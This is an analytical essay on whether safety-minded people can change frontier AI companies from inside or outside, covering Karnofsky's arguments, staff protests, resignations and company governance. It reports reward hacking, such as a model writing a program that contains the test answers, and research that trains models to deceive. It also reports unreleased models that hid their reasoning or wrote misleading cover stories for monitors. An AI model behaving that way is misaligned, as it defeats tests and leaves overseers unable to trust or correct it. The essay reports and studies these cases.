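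Other critics suspect that the large companies want protection from smaller ones. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that incumbents would write the rules for frontier developers and use them to keep others out. Anthropic, whose public offering raised $81 billion, could indeed afford mandatory testing and evaluators more easily than a smaller company could. The waiting period fits the suspicion less well. All the companies it covers would wait equally long, so the gaps between them would stay roughly the same, and any company too far behind to be covered would benefit.

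A leaked bill gives critics a better argument. In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress much weaker than the principles in Amodei's second essay. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further in most areas. An Anthropic policy official soon promised to change the language on state law. The company may have changed its position, or it may ask for less in private than in public.

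The restricted release of Mythos is the best evidence of real restraint, because Anthropic could have sold it more widely and, by its chief executive's account, gave up much of its lead. Even so, each company in these cases kept its place among the leaders and decided for itself when to resume. The cases are good evidence that frontier developers will accept delays of weeks or a few months, but little evidence that, if its rivals carried on, one would accept the years of delay that Lifland considers necessary.

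Embedded evaluators could resolve some of these doubts by comparing Anthropic's original training calendar with what it did, and by checking that staff don't use a new model for capability research during the 14 days. The second check would be difficult, because safety work is exempt and the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches pointed out that he named nobody who is doing so now.

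## The case for and against changing AI companies from within

Managers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decided to hold back models in 2026. Someone who worries about AI could therefore take a job at one of these companies and try to influence the next decision. Critics think people who do this mostly help the companies move faster.

### Five ways to reduce risk from inside

Some safety research needs the newest models and control over how they are trained. Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety strategy at Anthropic, gave examples in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. Researchers train a model to deceive people, then test whether they can detect or remove the deception. They also study reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by writing a program that just contains the test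 answers. One fix that seems to help is to tell the model during training that such tricks are allowed, and to forbid them once it is in use. Training then rewards the model for following instructions rather than for breaking them. Getting a fix adopted is the step most likely to fail, because if it slows training or makes a model less useful, researchers have to persuade the people responsible for the next launch to accept it.

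Staff can also write company policy. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. He thinks a written target makes a busy company do work it would otherwise put off. When Anthropic adopted its policy, its security team said it needed more people to meet the requirements, and got them. Lawmakers can also borrow from such policies. But enforcement is weak because a company can rewrite a rule that becomes too burdensome, and insiders can loosen the policies they write. Karnofsky, whose job included revising Anthropic's policy, said in the interview that the next version should drop promises to pause even if other companies don't. Anthropic dropped its promise seven months later.

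An insider who finds a serious fault may be able to block or delay a release. They are most likely to fail when the person with the final say must accept a definite loss of sales to prevent a harm that might not happen. Karnofsky's personal standard for halting development is high. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether stopping would prompt governments or rivals to act. A company that used this test and expected its rivals to continue would probably continue too.

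Karnofsky is most excited about making precautions cheap enough for rivals to copy. He compares this to solar power, which needed a lot of research before it could compete with coal. Anthropic put similar effort into its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. This approach is most likely to fail at getting the least careful company to adopt the precautions. Rivals most readily copy precautions that also improve their products. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers spread across the industry, but some critics see it as a commercial improvement that did little for safety.

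Some precautions, such as preventing sabotage, are useful even if few rivals copy them. If an attacker has sabotaged the models of seven out of ten companies, the world is much better off with three reliable models than with none. Protecting models from theft is less useful when only three of the ten companies do it, because a spy can steal a similar model from one of the other seven. Karnofsky has therefore become more interested in preventing sabotage.

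Finally, insiders can inform the public and lawmakers. Companies see how customers use their models and how unreleased models behave in tests, and publishing this information can help even if no rival changes anything. If this approach fails, it will probably be because companies decide not to publish. The most alarming findings may embarrass the company or reveal commercial secrets, as some of the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report would have.

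### Karnofsky's argument for competing

Karnofsky has strong personal ties to Anthropic. He is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, and works there under Jared Kaplan. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had hired him that January without announcing it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wasn't fully independent either. Karnofsky previously co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Wiblin and Harris (2023) disclosed in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* that it was 80,000 Hours' largest financial supporter.

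Wiblin put the family's stake in Anthropic at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, which was probably far too low. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Forbes estimated in early 2026 that each co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company. That stake would have been worth about $1.1 billion at the $60 billion valuation of early 2025, and about $36 billion at the $2 trillion valuation of November 2026. Karnofsky said that he doesn't care about money but didn't expect anyone to believe him, and that people should judge his arguments for themselves.

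Many critics see the AI race as a coordination failure, in which every company would rather slow down but fears that the others won't. On this view, a company that races is part of the problem. Karnofsky instead thinks several companies would not slow down even if all the others did, because their leaders don't believe in the danger or are willing to accept it. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome that slowdown, but he thinks losing these people's influence would do more harm than the slowdown would do good.

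He also argues that only a competitive company can reduce some of the risks. If a company far behind the leaders takes a precaution, that doesn't show that a leader could do the same and stay competitive. Few rivals would worry about losing staff to such a company, and it would have no frontier models of its own to study.

Events since the interview have weakened the claim about rivals. Wiblin suggested that some leaders might privately be more worried than they admitted, and Karnofsky replied that he would be very surprised if this were true of Musk or Zuckerberg. Fourteen months later, Musk and Altman both voiced support for pacing, which would slow the race. But such statements are easy to make, and OpenAI kept releasing models. Karnofsky also accepts that companies could solve the problem if each was going ahead only because of the others, but his argument holds if even one or two capable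 companies would refuse to slow down.

Competing doesn't necessarily make AI safer, even if leaving would change little. In a 2023 interview, Karnofsky said that a careful company could fund safety research, help shape regulation, and use the first very powerful AI systems to work on making later ones safe. He also warned that a company intent on winning could take the place of a more careful one and leave everyone less time to prepare.

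### How recruits could start a race to the top

Amodei described how hiring can spread good practices to other companies. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many joined because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was why they chose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

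Employees could plausibly change an AI company from within because a few hundred researchers can matter more to it than thousands of ordinary customers. Spending on safety may also help pay for itself by attracting good employees. Karnofsky thinks many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted the company to spend time and money on safety. If they are more productive than the people its rivals hire, Anthropic can spend that time and money and still keep up.

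The evidence for it is thin, however. Amodei gave no figures and named no practice that a rival had adopted in this way, and rivals may be interested in a practice without using it. The critic thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite X mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about what recruits want. Amodei makes his request after the candidate has accepted, so nobody needs to cite X to get the job, though a new employee may still want to please the chief executive. CA23 (2026) offers some independent support in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly critical post on the forum LessWrong, by accepting that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

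Rivals can also respond by paying more. Suppose a candidate would give up $200,000 a year to work for a company with better safeguards. A rival could match the safeguards or offer an extra $200,000. If it needs 50 such people, the higher pay would cost $10 million a year, so it would copy safeguards that cost less than that and raise pay instead of copying those that cost more. Competition for staff therefore works best for spreading the inexpensive precautions that Karnofsky favours, and would do little to make a rival give up months of sales.

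The case for changing companies from within also depends on where safety-minded people choose to work. If most of them joined the least careful companies, hoping to do more good there, those companies would find recruiting easier. Karnofsky suggests that eight or nine in ten should join the most responsible company they can find, and the rest should go elsewhere. But a company with nobody who cares about safety may not adopt even easy precautions, so Wiblin would first make sure that every company had at least a few people who do.

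### When a careful company speeds everyone up

The most serious objection to Anthropic's strategy is that a careful company is still a competitor. Amodei accepts that being ahead strengthens the race to the top but "also accelerates the field". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has listed ways Anthropic adds to the race, including its own chip team, $500 billion in deals for computing power, and its heavy use of Claude to develop new models. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, such as delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology requests and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Both lists could be accurate without showing whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall.

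An example with invented numbers shows what such a calculation would need. Suppose that only the first company to build a very powerful AI system can cause a disaster, and that every company would have a 10% chance of causing one. The total risk is then 10%, whoever wins. Now a careful company takes the place of an ordinary one. It has a 6% chance of causing a disaster if it is first, and it is first 30% of the time. But its presence makes the others hurry, which raises their risk to 11%. The total is

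0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 11% = 9.5%.

The careful company has lowered the total risk by half a percentage point. This gain disappears if the rivals' risk reaches about 11.7%, because 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 11.7% is almost exactly 10%. Changing one estimate at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| The careful company is first 20% of the time | 10.0% |
| The careful company's own risk is 8% | 10.1% |
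| Rivals' risk rises to 12% | 10.2% |
| Rivals copy its precautions, and their risk falls to 9% | 8.1% |

The effect on rivals matters most because a rival wins 70% of the time. A one-point change in the rivals' risk moves the total by 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 points for the same change in the careful company's own risk. The rivals' 11% is a net figure, since hurrying might add two points while copied precautions remove one. Researchers would have to estimate both effects to settle the dispute about Anthropic, and nobody has measured either.

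Winning more often doesn't necessarily help. If the careful company competed harder and was first 40% of the time, but raised its rivals' risk to 12%, the total risk would be 9.6%, slightly worse than before. People also disagree about how much a careful company needs to lead. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully, and thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for first place. CA23 doubts that a lead would be much use. It understands Anthropic's plan as getting ahead and then using the lead to do alignment research, but thinks Anthropic will probably have less than a month to do it.

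The example leaves out the possibility that any company's system, not only the first, could cause a disaster. In that case, another company would add a source of danger, however careful it was, unless it also made the others safer. Wiblin raised a related worry, that the least careful company might determine the outcome. Karnofsky replied that the side with more resources usually wins, just as the police generally keep order although criminals follow fewer rules. If careful companies had most of the computing power and customers, their AI systems could help detect and stop dangerous ones. He admitted that this would be much harder if the careless companies were ahead. It would also be harder with biological weapons, because a small group might do enormous damage before anyone could respond.

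### How working there may change people

Pay and shares could change people's judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. An employee who owned $5 million in shares and thought a long pause would halve their value would expect to lose $2.5 million if the company paused. Karnofsky calls this concern "totally legitimate", but adds that ideology and personal history distort people's views too, and that a company can do good without pure motives. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That reduces what they would personally gain, but someone who plans to give billions to good causes still has a reason to want the shares to rise.

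People who disagree with a company may also leave. Those with the strongest objections have the most reason to go, so the remaining staff may agree with management more on average, even if nobody changes their mind. A company can usually replace those who leave, and Karnofsky has observed that companies tend to replace safety staff with people from capability research. The replacements may know or care less about safety, but moving them also takes them away from making models more powerful, so a resignation could slow a company down a little.

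The same reasoning reduces the benefit of joining. If the person who would otherwise have been hired would do 80% as much good, a new employee adds only the remaining 20%. Someone who joins the safety team of a careless company may just free a colleague to return to capability research. An insider probably makes the biggest difference by doing something a replacement would not, such as noticing an unfamiliar danger or insisting on an unpopular test. Karnofsky mentioned an essay by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on how much a very small group could achieve inside a company. But his impression is that people who chose a company because it seemed to need them more have usually been disappointed.

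Safety staff can also make a company look more responsible than it is. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (Shapira), she said, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." If respected researchers work there, lawmakers may assume that the situation is under control. The reply is that lawmakers also take a warning more seriously when it comes from someone who has seen the models. The company might also still look responsible if these researchers resigned, because much ordinary training work makes models follow instructions better and can pass for safety research.

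Working at an AI company may limit a person's ability to warn the public. An employee who calls for the whole industry to stop may lose permission to give interviews, or lose the trust of the managers they hope to persuade. The safety researcher Joe Carlsmith showed *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. This shows that a company may see its employees' opinions before the public does, but it isn't evidence that anyone asked him to change the text.

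Some Anthropic staff, such as Evan Hubinger, speak very openly about the danger. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. But he is married to Anthropic's president, so he can probably take more risks than a junior researcher. He also doubts that speaking out achieves much, since he does it constantly and sees little effect. He expects political change to come from new evidence or a visible accident. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view to some extent, because it helped to persuade Amodei to call for pacing.

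### Working from outside

The main advantage of working outside the companies is independence. A researcher with no shares or employer in the industry can call a model unsafe without risking a career there, and the public has less reason to suspect a hidden motive. Karnofsky acknowledges this advantage, but he had little independence to give up. He joined Anthropic partly because his marriage meant that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked. Most people choosing between a company and a nonprofit would give up more independence than he did by joining the company, and he doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work at Anthropic.

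Outsiders can also put pressure on a company through bad publicity, lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Karnofsky's model is a farm animal welfare campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, that asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Many companies agreed quickly, sometimes after only a handful of protesters turned up, and Karnofsky estimated that about half of the promises, maybe more, had been kept. He thinks the campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals.

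AI companies are bigger than many food companies and may find it easier to ignore protests. Wiblin pointed out that xAI carried on after its chatbot Grok called itself Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, despite wide press coverage. Karnofsky suggested that critics should instead try to influence employees, through press coverage that affects how those employees feel about their company. A company that then had trouble hiring would have a reason to improve. Outside criticism could therefore strengthen the recruiting pressure that Amodei described.

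Elmore goes further and publicly criticises individuals who join AI companies, including Carlsmith, whom she called a sellout. Her criticism probably most affects people who already share her fears, many of whom would otherwise choose Anthropic. A company whose staff dismiss the danger would lose few recruits. Shaming could therefore weaken the careful companies most. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether those companies reduce the total risk, which the worked example leaves open.

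The main disadvantage of working outside AI companies is poor access, since outside researchers can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. But open models are now only months behind closed ones, so outsiders can run many of the experiments on deception and reward hacking that once required a job at a frontier developer.

Outsiders are also freer to demand strict laws. Karnofsky sees no way to make the risk from AI low without government policy, because low risk would require everyone to follow the same rules. But he thinks Anthropic was right not to support a licensing system for AI when many safety advocates wanted one, because the company's support would not have produced a law and would have badly damaged its credibility. A campaign group has less to lose by asking for something Congress will reject, and its demands can make a company's more modest proposals easier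 to pass.

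## What staff, boards and outside critics have changed

The arguments for working inside an AI company and for attacking it from outside both depend on what each has achieved so far. The best-known public episodes are below, though a change that quickly followed a protest may have had another cause.

| Episode | What people wanted | Their leverage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | An end to Google's military work | A staff letter and resignations | Google decided to give up the contract about two months later |
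| Departures from OpenAI, 2020 to 2021 | A more careful AI company | Their skills | They founded Anthropic |
| OpenAI's board crisis, 2023 | Directors wanted a new chief executive, and staff wanted the old one back | The directors' votes, and the staff's threat to leave | Altman returned after five days |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Freedom to criticise the company | A refusal to sign, then press reports | OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week |
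| Two resignations, February 2026 | No advertising in ChatGPT, and decisions that matched Anthropic's values | Public statements | No visible change |
| The staff letter of July 2026 | Government help in making a slowdown possible | More than 1,100 names | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day or so |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Coordination, perhaps a pause | A post with over 115 million views | Four company leaders backed pacing four days later |
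| Staff doubts about unreleased models, November 2026 | No release, or no further training | Anonymous interviews | Members of Congress called for action |

### Google staff and Project Maven

Under Project Maven, Google helped the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI. By early April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned. In early June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

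Few staff protests have had such a clear result. It helped that the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although some managers hoped it would lead to much more military work. Google also depended on researchers whom its rivals were eager to hire, and outside academics had joined the protest.

The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the military's use of AI. Google later removed the ban on weapons from its principles, in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it.

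### Leaving OpenAI to start a rival

Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety. Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president for research and, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, had written most of its charter. Despite that influence, he apparently didn't think he could change the company's course by staying.

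The group made no public demand, so it's hard to say whether their departure changed OpenAI. The company lost several senior people who worried about safety, and it released ChatGPT less than two years later. The departure's much larger effect was to create a competitor, Anthropic. In November 2023 Amodei rejected a proposal to merge the two companies, according to Observer. A merger would have ended one of the closest rivalries in the industry, but it would also have given a single company more power.

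### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. They had the legal power to do so. Time explained that the company's structure, which Altman had helped design, gave them no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

But the directors couldn't make anyone stay. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

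Staff pressure was very effective here, but staff used it against a board that was trying to restrain its chief executive. The directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour and hadn't pointed to a dangerous model, so the crisis was not simply a contest between safety and profit. The directors also explained so little that employees who might have shared their worries had no clear reason to support the board.

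The dismissal also threatened the value of the employees' own shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft needed the researchers to rebuild OpenAI's research, and its offer of jobs made their threat to leave credible. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous project would face the same problem unless it had persuaded many of the staff beforehand.

### Silence in exchange for shares

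Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. Altman acknowledged the criticism and said OpenAI had "a lot more to do". OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike's statement. The timing suggests the board was responding to the resignations, but the company was also dealing with a scandal about its exit agreements.

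OpenAI pays staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs to keep, over time. On 17 May the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose equity that had already vested, which for many was most of their wealth. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. He apparently gave up a large stake by refusing, according to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026). A day after the Vox report, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to vested equity. Within a week OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism.

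This is probably the best example of a change that needed pressure from both inside and outside the company. Kokotajlo's refusal alone had done OpenAI little harm, and Vox could hardly have exposed a secret agreement without former employees and documents. OpenAI also had a strong reason to give in quickly, because every current employee could see that the same terms might one day apply to them.

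In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to directors and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. Little changed immediately beyond what OpenAI had already conceded. But in September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which is close to part of the letter's request for anonymous reporting.

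### Two resignations in February 2026

The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, but the company went ahead with them. In a New York Times essay, she warned that people tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and careers, and that an advertising business built on such information could give OpenAI reasons to manipulate them. She also feared that the company was already weakening its principles "to maximize engagement", Scripps News reported.

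Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make sure the organisation's values really governed its actions. He didn't ask for a specific change, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he left partly to write poetry. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. No public evidence connects the two events, but his departure didn't prevent the change.

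When an employee resigns, the company loses one worker and gets some bad publicity. Advertising could bring OpenAI new income for years, so one resignation was unlikely to outweigh it. Hitzig's essay may still have helped customers or legislators understand the problem, but that effect would be slow and hard to trace.

### A letter that executives signed too

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, and the total had reached 1,224 by the time thezvi wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The larger figure is less than a quarter of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic alone employed at the end of September.

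The signatories included Amodei and four of his co-founders, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, so the letter was more a joint appeal to the government than an attempt by employees to put pressure on their bosses. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

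The letter attracted so many names partly because it called only for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Signatories could disagree about almost everything else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that the world had to slow down.

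OpenAI and Anthropic quickly welcomed the idea. Altman said on a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment.

The letter probably helped most by showing employees and legislators how many people shared the worry behind it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. People have much more reason to speak up if they know that a thousand colleagues and several executives agree with them than if they think they are alone. The letter probably didn't change the companies' positions. In June Anthropic had already written that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development, and Altman and Pachocki had said that a global body should eventually be able to help with this. OpenAI had also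 admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts quoted by Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He called for more coordination between companies and suggested they might have to stop improving their models' capabilities for a while.

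The timing of the whistleblower's departure made him more credible. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that he left after four months, two months before his equity would have vested. He therefore no longer had anything to gain from exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's technology was. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly.

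Coxon's evidence about safety is weaker than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and he didn't report any test that the company had skipped. He was worried about what would happen later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also gave useful testimony about how Anthropic's staff think about rivals, saying that they sometimes exaggerated the threat from OpenAI and China, which helped them justify going faster.

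Colleagues supported Coxon publicly. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly destroy his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers sound more moderate in the press than in private.

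The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies. An Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying. Six people said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Others were organising, some of them in a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

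Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation probably didn't change Amodei's mind, since he gave other reasons for the change and is unlikely to have worked out his detailed plan in four days. According to The Irish Times, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting about the danger since July. Coxon may have affected when the announcement came and how many people paid attention to it. If executives already shared his fears, his resignation would have made it easier for them to say so.

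### Staff doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' debates described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources also said that in some internal tests the models were difficult or impossible to control.

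The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only inside the companies. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits first, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

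If staff only persuaded a company to keep its models internal, they might make the situation worse, because outsiders would know less about how the company used those models. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

The article can't have caused OpenAI's new requirements or Anthropic's delay in pretraining, because both companies had disclosed them earlier. Staff may have influenced both decisions in private, long before they spoke to a reporter.

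The article's clearest effect was in Congress. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until the following year. Both are Democrats, and Republicans controlled both chambers, so they would have needed Republican votes to pass a law. Anonymous sources can't easily testify in public, so legislators would have to protect the witnesses or demand documents from the companies to turn such a warning into evidence.

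### Disputes that stay private

Public episodes are a biased sample of what happens inside companies. Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections in a year and managers accept 40. Outsiders hear about only one of the 40 successes, because companies rarely announce that they nearly did something dangerous. They hear about six of the 60 failures, because people resign or talk to a reporter. Staff then appear to have won one of seven disputes, or 14%, when they actually won 40%.

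The bias can also make staff seem more successful than they were. Maven is famous partly because the protest worked, and nobody keeps a list of petitions that gathered 30 signatures and were forgotten. If journalists reported half the successes and only three of the failures, staff would appear to have won 87% of their disputes.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputation. "AI workers" can include people whose work doesn't involve frontier models, so the figure may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. But even if a much smaller share of those companies' staff keep quiet, managers could think a plan has general support when many people in the room have doubts.

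### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Staff who fail to persuade their managers might still hope that someone with formal power will step in. Anthropic's founders designed their company with OpenAI's history in mind. According to Time, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers during the crisis at OpenAI that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees, with no financial interest in the company, who elect most of its directors and can remove those directors through a special class of shares, Class T. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to replace the directors who supported it and rely on the new majority to overrule or replace him.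 This could counter a lasting change in the company's direction, but it would be a slow way to stop an imminent release.

A single Class F share, owned by a company the founders control, gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share. Four people can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined, including on the election of directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Other investors couldn't use an ordinary vote to force either faster releases or more caution.

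Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which let them vote only on what Anthropic's prospectus calls "certain limited matters". thezvi read the filing as giving employees votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the trustees without threatening to leave the way OpenAI's staff did. But most of the votes would belong to people with a lot of equity to give away, whose donations would be worth more if the share price rose.

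The ability to overrule the Trust isn't entirely new. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by people who helped design the Trust, describes a check on the trustees by a large majority of stockholders. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and its commitments more important. The account describes the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

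The people in these positions matter as much as the rules. According to KSL, the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the Trust, and the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. thezvi thinks the Trust looks well suited to general governance but not to AI safety. Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and governance committee, which most listed companies leave to independent directors.

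When most of the founders have left and the Class F share has expired, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This will protect the board from a sudden takeover, but it will also slow any effort to replace a board that neglects safety.

### OpenAI's board and safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust, because it appoints all of the corporation's directors. But when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would have had to discipline a company they were also running.

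The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up after the resignations of 2024, is a more direct check. Altman was a member until September 2024, when the committee became independent of management under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It can delay a model's release until the company addresses the committee's concerns, which is much quicker than replacing directors. But like OpenAI's old board, it would need enough staff support to survive a serious fight with the chief executive.

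### Reporters, attorneys general and legislators

Outsiders also helped decide OpenAI's structure. In December 2024 the company proposed a plan under which its nonprofit would have lost control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit, could have gone to court to stop it. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, academics and campaigners asked them to do so. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

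The former employees had no vote, so they couldn't have stopped the plan themselves. They offered first-hand testimony about why the nonprofit's control had mattered to people who joined OpenAI. The attorneys general might have acted without them, and Musk was also suing OpenAI over its structure. The episode shows the value of a legal power that a company can't ignore, but not that the former employees' support was necessary.

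Press reports can bring quick changes when a company's private conduct contradicts its public image. For example, Anthropic promised to revise the language on state law in its draft federal bill soon after Politico reported on it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours objected that the draft would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, accept independent evaluations or report incidents. He also criticized the draft because an order to stop training would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove its whole case again. Anthropic's promise didn't cover this weak federal power to halt a model.

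Wiblin thinks this sort of pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort people have put into it. He thinks it works partly because many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies are afraid of losing staff. He makes this argument to recruit more critics, and he could more easily think of campaigns that succeeded than of ones nobody noticed.

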